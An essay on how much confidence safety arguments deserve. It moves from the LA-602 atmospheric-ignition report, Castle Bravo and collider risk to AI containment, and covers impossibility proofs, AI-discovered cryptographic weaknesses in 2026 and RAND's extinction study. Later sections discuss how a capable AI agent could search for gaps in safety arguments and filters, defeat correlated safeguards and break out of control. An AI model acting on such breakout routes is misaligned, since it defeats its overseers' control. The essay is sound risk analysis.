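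Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". At lower temperatures the loss was thousands of times greater than the gain. They found it disquieting that the ratio shrank as the temperature rose, but it never fell below about 1.6, so the air would always lose energy faster than burning released it.

This rules out every route that depends on nitrogen fusion, including routes nobody has described. A fire needs a net gain of energy to spread, no matter who builds the bomb, what shape it is, or where it goes off, so the net gain is a shared bottleneck in the sense used earlier.

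The narrow margin of 1.6 applies only at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, and Trinity heated the air to a few million. The hot region would also have to be wide enough to stop the fast helium nuclei that fusion produces, which travel about 57 metres through air. The report estimated that heating that much air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, collisions between hot electrons and light would remove more energy.

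The report nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. It also mentioned a distant possibility that the atmosphere could sustain "some other less simple mode of burning". The physicists had no doubt that a fire needs a net gain of energy, but they could not be sure they had counted every gain and loss correctly.

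Some of the further work was done in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Because of secrecy, the experimenters were not directly told why the data was needed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, whereas the largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

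### The "three in a million" figure

Many people have heard that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation then showed it to be slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

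So three in a million was the most risk that Compton would accept, and *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, interprets the passage the same way. Later writers presented this limit as the risk itself, as H.C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, did in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. The number has also changed. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

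Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote, adding that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 supports Bethe to the extent that it contains no probability of ignition. An energy balance gives the factor by which losses exceed gains. Getting a probability from it would require an estimate of how likely the inputs are to be wrong by more than that factor. If Compton did have a figure in mind, it probably expressed doubt about the inputs, and it is a little suspicious that the figure came out just under the limit he had set.

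Bethe had been more cautious thirty years earlier, in an article for the same magazine (Bethe 1946) written before the US Navy's bomb tests in the Pacific, one of which was to be underwater. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had written to him, worried that even the best human mind lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen in such new territory. Bethe answered this general fear by calculating that, even in water as hot as the centre of the sun, which he put at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce at least 10^26 times too little energy to sustain themselves. A bomb would heat the water to only about a million degrees.

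Bethe also cited evidence from outside the calculation. Stars contain the same elements as air and water and are hotter than anything near a bomb, yet they burn for millions or billions of years without exploding. He treated this as supplementary because physicists' figures for the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical. He added that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. He also allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance of our concepts of theoretical physics being false". This is consistent with his calling ignition impossible, because ignition is impossible if the physics is right, but the word "impossible" leaves out that condition.

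### A formula for argument failure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that "if" into a formula. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can calculate only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound. People who have to decide whether to run the experiment need P(X), the probability of catastrophe all things considered:

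P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

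The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

Other inputs give very different results:

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
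|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Zero ("impossible") | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Once the calculated risk is very small, reducing it further barely changes the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about particle colliders, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40. Even with a calculated risk of 10^-40, the overall risk is still about one in a million if the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand. Reducing the overall risk further requires lowering one of those two figures.

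The third row shows why argument failure matters less for the larger estimates in the AI debate. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent doesn't need to worry much about a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, but that chance is a thousand times larger than an estimate of one in a million.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the calculated risk is close to zero, nearly any other value would be higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubt should lower a calculated risk that is close to 100 percent.

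### How often arguments fail

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its model of the particular situation, or in its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. An argument is sound only if it gets the theory, the model and the arithmetic right, so if each has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere is about three in a thousand.

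Ord and colleagues first use retractions from scientific journals to estimate how common serious flaws are. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get simple sums right, suggest that 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

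None of these figures directly measures the chance that a safety argument is wrong, which is what the formula requires. They may overstate it, because a rounding error rarely changes a conclusion and a safety report on the end of the world receives more checking than an ordinary paper. They may also understate it, because journals retract only some of the papers that deserve it and a safety argument in a new field may have no close precedent to check it against. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting estimate for a careful new argument, but an estimate of one in a billion would need exceptionally strong justification.

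Experts can also disagree widely about how likely a single machine is to fail. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that they put the risk at around 1 in 100. The programme lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011.

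### Castle Bravo

The nuclear weapon designers at Los Alamos themselves provided an example of argument failure. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, they exploded a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives their best guess of its yield as 6 megatons, with an expected range of 4 to 8, though other accounts of the prediction differ by about a megaton. The bomb produced 15 megatons, almost twice the most they had thought possible.

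The cause was a reaction the designers had left out. The bomb's solid fuel contained two forms of lithium, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the lighter form, lithium-6, made up 40 percent of the lithium. The designers expected the lithium-6 to react and the rest, lithium-7, to be more or less inert. But as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains, neutrons from the explosion also broke up the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses.

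Fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It contaminated inhabited islands, where some people mistook the radioactive powder for snow and played in it, according to Brookings. An estimated 665 Marshall Islanders were overexposed to radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat 80 miles away, and one of the crew died.

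Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory well enough. The designers also had good reason to be careful, and they worked at the laboratory that had produced LA-602 eight years before. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for errors in the reactions they had included but not for a reaction they had left out, and a list of breakout routes can likewise leave out a route.

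An error as large as Castle Bravo's would not overturn the case against igniting the atmosphere. A factor of 2.5 would wipe out a margin of 1.6, but the margin shrinks to 1.6 only at a temperature more than ten thousand times higher than Trinity produced. The error would make no difference to that temperature gap or to a margin of 10^26. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also exaggerated the danger on purpose wherever they were unsure, whereas the Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield. Such predictions can be too high as well as too low. Five weeks after Bravo, designers from a different laboratory expected about 1 megaton from a bomb called Koon and got 0.11.

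### Colliders and independent arguments

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light to learn what they are made of. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared a collider might make "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or might cause empty space to change into a lower-energy state in which nothing could live.

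The most general reply is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars without destroying them. Many of these particles have far more energy than any collider can reach. Because this argument relies on what has already happened, it covers even dangers that nobody has thought of, provided that they come from the energy of the collision.

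The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, however. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products move very fast and may fly straight through the planet. A collider smashes two beams head-on, so its products can be slow enough to stay behind. A 1999 study of an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, addressed this problem for strange matter by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Any strange matter they made would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, which astronomers would notice as extra stellar explosions. The study used the number of explosions astronomers actually see to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the machine ran.

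Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than 2 in a billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because most errors would not mean the end of the world. With a 0.3 percent chance of error, the second term of the formula exceeds 2 in a billion only if the risk of catastrophe given an error is above roughly 1 in 1.5 million.

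The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. Even if collisions sometimes destroyed planets, all observers would live on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument by basing it on when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Experts had relied on a flawed argument for years without noticing, which is the kind of error the formula accounts for. The conclusion survived the correction, but one case can't show how often that happens.

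Mangano and another physicist, Steven Giddings, argued in three layers that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. They first argued that several different physical theories imply such tiny black holes would evaporate almost instantly. If they lasted instead, cosmic rays would have been making them too, and any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, evidently without harm. Only black holes that last and also lose their charge could pass through the Earth unnoticed when made by cosmic rays, yet remain in it when made by a collider. Present physics gives no reason to expect that combination.

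In case that is wrong as well, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even an uncharged black hole. A black hole that could consume the Earth quickly could also consume one of these stars quickly, and cosmic rays would have been producing such black holes inside them for as long as they have existed. Astronomers see many such stars that are far too old for this to be happening. The remaining possibility is a black hole that grows so slowly that it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth.

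The layers help because a catastrophe requires all of them to be wrong. If each has a 1 percent chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared mistake that would undermine all three raises the chance that they all fail to about one in a thousand. An argument from the ages of stars strengthens one based on the theory of evaporation because it uses different evidence and could be right even if that theory is false. A second calculation based on the same theory would add much less.

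Ord and colleagues praised this work but did not think it should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall risk of catastrophe would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance that the safety argument is flawed were only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument that it was that low. The Earth's survival through years of LHC operation since then doesn't show whether they were right, because they also thought survival was overwhelmingly likely.

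### Can any risk be negligible?

Ord and colleagues argue that some risks can be treated as negligible even though any safety argument might be flawed. For example, nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world through some unknown physics. But since nobody can describe a plausible way for that to happen, they say, keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. They also point out that a leftover risk is acceptable when it is small enough compared with the stakes.

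A more general reply is that P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, can itself be tiny when the other evidence is strong, as in the last row of the table. P(X|not A) is the risk that a reasonable person would assign on all the other evidence, after setting the flawed argument aside. If someone found a mistake in LA-602, the air would be no easier to ignite, and the evidence from the stars and from every nuclear test since 1945 would remain. Most mistakes would not matter, because ignition would be possible only if the calculated safety margin were too large by a vast factor.

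People can also justify very small probabilities when they understand the mechanism well. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

The formula's weakness is that it leaves P(X|not A) open, so people can get almost any answer by choosing that value. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, raising P(X|not A) from one in a billion to one in two raises the total from one in a billion to one in 2,000. The formula therefore cannot show that the LHC was dangerous or that AI is, but it means that anyone who claims a very small total has to defend a value for P(X|not A), even if their argument looks sound.

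Price thinks this burden is especially heavy when the possible loss is very large. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, which is why emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack. Price suggests the safety of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk that AI might wipe out humanity. Suppose this risk would be 10 percent if an AI safety argument were flawed. To meet Price's limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be no more than one in a million.

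A critic could object that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts the objection as reasonable where the probability is tiny, but denies that it applies to AI, because experts in the field suggest probabilities that are far from tiny. That answer depends on those experts' judgement, so it can't help show that their judgement is right.

### Hazards that search for a way through

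The formula applies unchanged to AI, but P(X|not A) is likely to be larger for AI than it was for igniting the atmosphere. If LA-602 had overlooked some special arrangement of hot gas that could keep burning, the explosion in New Mexico would have produced that arrangement only by chance. A capable AI agent trying to get past a barrier, or a person trying to misuse a model, can look for a case that the safety argument doesn't cover and deliberately exploit it.

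Suppose a content filter stops every dangerous request except for one wording in a million. If people typed at random, one attempt in a million would get through. A program that tried a thousand random wordings a second would get through in about 17 minutes on average, and one that learned from its failures would probably need less time. The filter has the same flaw in both cases, but the chance that the flaw leads to harm is higher with the program. In the table above, raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 made the overall risk 500 times larger.

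Having several safeguards also helps less against an attacker who is searching for a way through. An attacker with the skill to defeat one safeguard is more likely to have the skill to defeat the next, and someone who steals an administrator's password may get past several at once. In the physics case, the evidence from white dwarfs is no less reliable if a theory about black holes fails.

The claim that AI breakout will fail also lacks evidence from nature. Before anyone built a collider, cosmic rays had struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. No AI system more capable than today's has yet tried to escape, so there is no comparable record of failed attempts. The closest record is that of human hackers, who often succeed.

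An adversary does have limits. No agent, however clever, could have ignited the atmosphere with the Trinity bomb, so an argument from physics is as good against an attacker as against an accident. Attackers can also run out of time or get caught, and defenders can find the same flaws and fix them first. An AI system with no inclination to get out is closer to a passive hazard, until someone with a motive starts using it.

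The method of LA-602 is harder to apply to AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate the danger without knowing the true figures because they had an upper limit for it. They could assume that the nuclei fused whenever they touched and released the most energy that the reaction allowed. Nobody knows a similar limit for what a future AI system could think of or do, so someone trying to show that even the most capable system would fail does not know what to put into the calculation.

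## What mathematics can and cannot prove about unknown attacks

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. Euclid didn't have to examine the primes one by one to prove that there is no largest prime number. Similarly, a proof that no program could get past some barrier would apply to even the most capable programs, and its author would not need to know the limits of what AI can do. Since the 1930s, computer scientists have studied what such proofs can achieve, and one of their earliest results was that some guarantees cannot exist.

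### Why no program can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This question is called the halting problem. Suppose a checker always answered it correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "stops", the program runs for ever, and if it outputs "runs for ever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can always be right.

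*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to show that nobody can build a perfect checker for harm either. Any program can be run in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and followed by an instruction that harms people. The combined program then does harm exactly when the original program stops. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could run it on the combined program to find out whether the original stops, but Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

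In 1990, someone could have written a short program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and launched a missile if it found one. The program would have been harmless because no counterexample exists, but nobody could be certain of that until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994. A checker that correctly judged whether every possible program was harmful would have had to settle that question and every other question of the same kind.

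To apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input is the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting such a machine would be as hard as predicting every program, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

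### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system does what its designers specified.

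A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solved for a limited set of cases, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example shows. They compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which is about how much a very small program can write before it stops. An early draft of their paper (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentioned about 40 tiny machines that people believed, but had not proved, would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the last of the nearly 17 trillion machines of that size.

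The proof also does not rule out a checker that approves a program only after proving it safe and rejects all others, including many that are safe. In 1990 such a checker would have rejected the Fermat program. A checker that rejects everything would be easy to build but useless. The theorem does not determine how many useful programs a better checker could approve, which is an engineering question.

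Alfonseca and colleagues rule out isolation partly by how they define containment. They count a machine as containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a vault doesn't count, because that blocks its harmless actions too. They also object that isolation would give up the benefits of having the machine. Their impossibility proof therefore applies only to combining perfect safety with full use.

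Their practical objection is stronger. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could ever cover a machine that takes in the whole state of the world. CSER answers that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, but accepts that its behaviour might still be too complicated to predict in practice. A proof also needs a written specification. An operating system has one, but nobody has written one for "does not harm people" that covers everything the phrase means.

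But people can have good reason to be confident without proof. The 2016 draft observes that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and people reasonably open apps anyway. The draft expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence. That may be right, but computability theory can't settle it, because the halting problem would be just as unsolvable if every AI system ever built were harmless.

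### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He based a 2022 paper on the difficulty of understanding and predicting such systems, according to Tamlyn Hunt's opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* makes a similar case, drawing on Yampolskiy and on Alfonseca and colleagues.

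Haider defines complete control as predicting all of an AI system's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Nobody has that kind of control over an employee or a dog, and containment doesn't require it. A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can be sure that it will make only legal ones if the software that runs the board rejects all others.

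One argument uses the order "Disobey this order", which no system can obey without disobeying it. This proves that no system can carry out every order, but operators lose nothing if that one can't be carried out.

A more substantial argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an AI system takes only actions that it can prove to be good, and it wants to build a more powerful successor. It would have to trust the successor's proofs in general, without checking each one. But a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, so the AI system cannot prove the soundness of a successor that reasons at least as powerfully as it does. This is an obstacle to certifying a long chain of self-improving systems, but people can still prove particular facts about one system or forbid it to build successors.

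Yampolskiy agrees that solutions could still be probabilistic, and Alfonseca and colleagues similarly concede an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The numerical version of the claim that every route will fail depends on the size of that error rate, which the proofs do not provide. Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely. Both accept the same impossibility arguments, yet their estimates differ by a factor of ten billion, so the estimates must come mostly from something other than those arguments.

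Hunt is pessimistic because he expects a superintelligent system to exploit any hole, however small. As with the content filter in the previous section, a low error rate on random inputs offers little assurance when someone is choosing the inputs. But the argument holds only if a hole exists within the system's reach and the system would look for it, and neither follows from the theorems. They prove that no general test can be perfect for every possible program, but not that breakout is likely, or even that it is possible for any particular system.

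### How cryptographers prove security

Cryptographers have spent decades trying to prove that opponents will fail even if they use methods nobody has thought of. For one cipher, the one-time pad, they have succeeded completely. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Anyone who intercepts the result, no matter how intelligent they are or how much computing power they have, learns nothing except the message's length, because every message of that length is equally consistent with it.

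The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. In the 1940s Soviet officials reused some of their pads, and American codebreakers read parts of the messages. This didn't refute the proof, because the reused keys didn't meet its assumptions.

One-time pads are impractical for most purposes because both sides need a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Most cryptography on the internet relies instead on problems that seem too hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient method exists. Like the claim that every route to AI breakout will fail, it covers methods that nobody has found.

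Cryptographers connect a system to such a problem through a proof by reduction, which shows that anyone with an efficient way to break the system could use it to solve the hard problem efficiently. So if the problem really is hard, every efficient attack of the kind the proof covers will fail, including attacks nobody has imagined.

This is a great improvement on checking attacks one at a time, since researchers can concentrate on a single problem that many people have studied. But the doubt about the system has only moved to the assumption. If the problem turns out to be easy, the reduction is still valid and the system may still be insecure. (A stolen password or a programming error can also defeat a system without anyone solving the hard problem.)

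Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely over the internet, assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People believe the assumptions largely because many capable mathematicians have tried to solve the problems and failed. Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI might break these assumptions.

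### The assumptions that failed in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person working with the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

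The attack halved the effective key length. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack, but doubling the key size to restore the original security would remove much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) sees this as the review process working, since nobody was using the scheme yet. That is fair, but the first two years of review missed the flaw. The risk of late discovery also predates the use of AI to find flaws. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

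In October, two assumptions that had lasted much longer were overturned. Both concern the speed of algorithms rather than secrecy. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many researchers assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent.

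*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 percent of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead. But the result disproves the hypotheses, because they ruled out any reduction in the exponents.

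The history of these two problems shows how a long record of failure can mislead. The new algorithm builds on results published in 1981 and 1982, so important parts of it had been available for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Other researchers had proved that certain kinds of algorithm could never beat the textbook methods. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which is of a different kind.

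The assumptions also failed together. Researchers had used reductions to show that many other problems were at least as hard as these two, or that they were all hard if one problem was, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams could use one new method to get faster algorithms for many problems. They regard this as a success for their field, which has always mainly studied the connections between problems. But for anyone relying on the problems being hard, the connections meant that many apparently separate barriers had a common weakness.

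On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the systems affected and are withholding their methods. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred from a US government advisory that the discoveries probably affect a widely used family of systems based on elliptic curves. (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls this reading between the lines.)

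Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that the weaknesses "have always existed". An attack was therefore possible for as long as people had used the affected systems, even if nobody knew of one.

### The assumptions that held

Much of the most important cryptography was not broken that year. The discoveries announced on 5 December do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

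In November an internal Claude model produced four papers on lattice cryptography. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a possible attack by a future quantum computer, while the other three support the security of lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel found no new attack by ordinary computers, but expected researchers to improve the quantum one. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remained confident in its standards.

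AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, also remains unbroken. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but that version uses 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10, and the attack is impractical even then. In complexity theory, Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, another well-known assumption about which problems are hard.

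These results are a reason not to conclude that every assumption will fail once AI is good enough. News reports are also a biased sample, since an assumption that survives another month of attacks rarely makes headlines. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, denies that the foundations of digital security are crumbling. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should depend on whether it withstands rigorous scrutiny and adapts to discoveries, rather than on the absence of attacks.

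### How much a failed attempt proves

The value of scrutiny depends on how likely it was to find a flaw. Let f be the probability that a system has a flaw, and let d be the probability that the people searching would have found the flaw if it existed. If they search and find nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes:

P(flaw | nothing found) = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

Suppose f is 20 percent. If the searchers had a 90 percent chance of finding a flaw, their failure lowers the probability that one exists to about 2.4 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, their failure lowers it only to about 18 percent.

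More searches don't necessarily solve this. Suppose all the searchers use the same methods, and there is a 50 percent chance that those methods could not find a flaw even if one existed. Then d cannot rise above 50 percent however many people search, and the probability of a flaw cannot fall below about 11 percent. Lowering it further takes different methods or more skill. Years of failure by people with similar training may therefore be weaker evidence against a flaw than they seem.

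AI has quickly become better at cryptanalysis. According to Anthropic, models went within a year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in July five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength ones on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems.

Finding an attack takes effort as well as skill. When an Anthropic researcher first set Claude to work on the weakened version of AES, it kept concluding that there was nothing to find because AES was the most studied cipher. It found the improved attack only after the researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. Anyone who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure by a very capable attacker, even though the same model could find the attack.

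A failed attack is also stronger evidence of security when the attacker is more skilled. Valsorda takes some comfort from the lattice results, because they show that AI companies are examining the new standards and have found no better attack. Surviving a serious attempt by the models of late 2026 is better evidence than surviving only human review in 2020. That evidence weakens when more capable models appear, because they may find attacks that earlier models missed.

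Cryptographers prepare for unknown attacks by not relying on a single assumption. The panel that reviewed the lattice papers recommended combining systems built on different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery does not defeat them all. Cryptographers also publish their designs, agree on exactly what counts as a break, and invite anyone to try to break them.

Nobody has found a well-studied hard problem that an AI system would have to solve to break out, so people who claim that every breakout route will fail cannot base their case on one. An argument based on such a problem could cover at most part of the defence. Encrypting a model's files, for example, would force a thief without the key to solve a hard problem, but would not stop a thief who had the key.

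The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. Mythos Preview had HAWK's full public design and could work on it for days without anyone trying to stop it. An AI system trying to break out might have neither advantage.

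## Studies that list the routes, and what such lists leave out

When no proof or law of nature covers every route to a catastrophe, researchers can list the routes and examine them one by one. Engineers have long done this for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and some researchers now do it for AI. Such a study can show that a particular route is harder or easier than people assumed. But the list may omit some routes, and psychologists have measured how poorly people allow for such omissions.

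### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

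The RAND researchers examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). They considered three nuclear possibilities, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system might trick officials into launching, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if all the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, Vermeer writes, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

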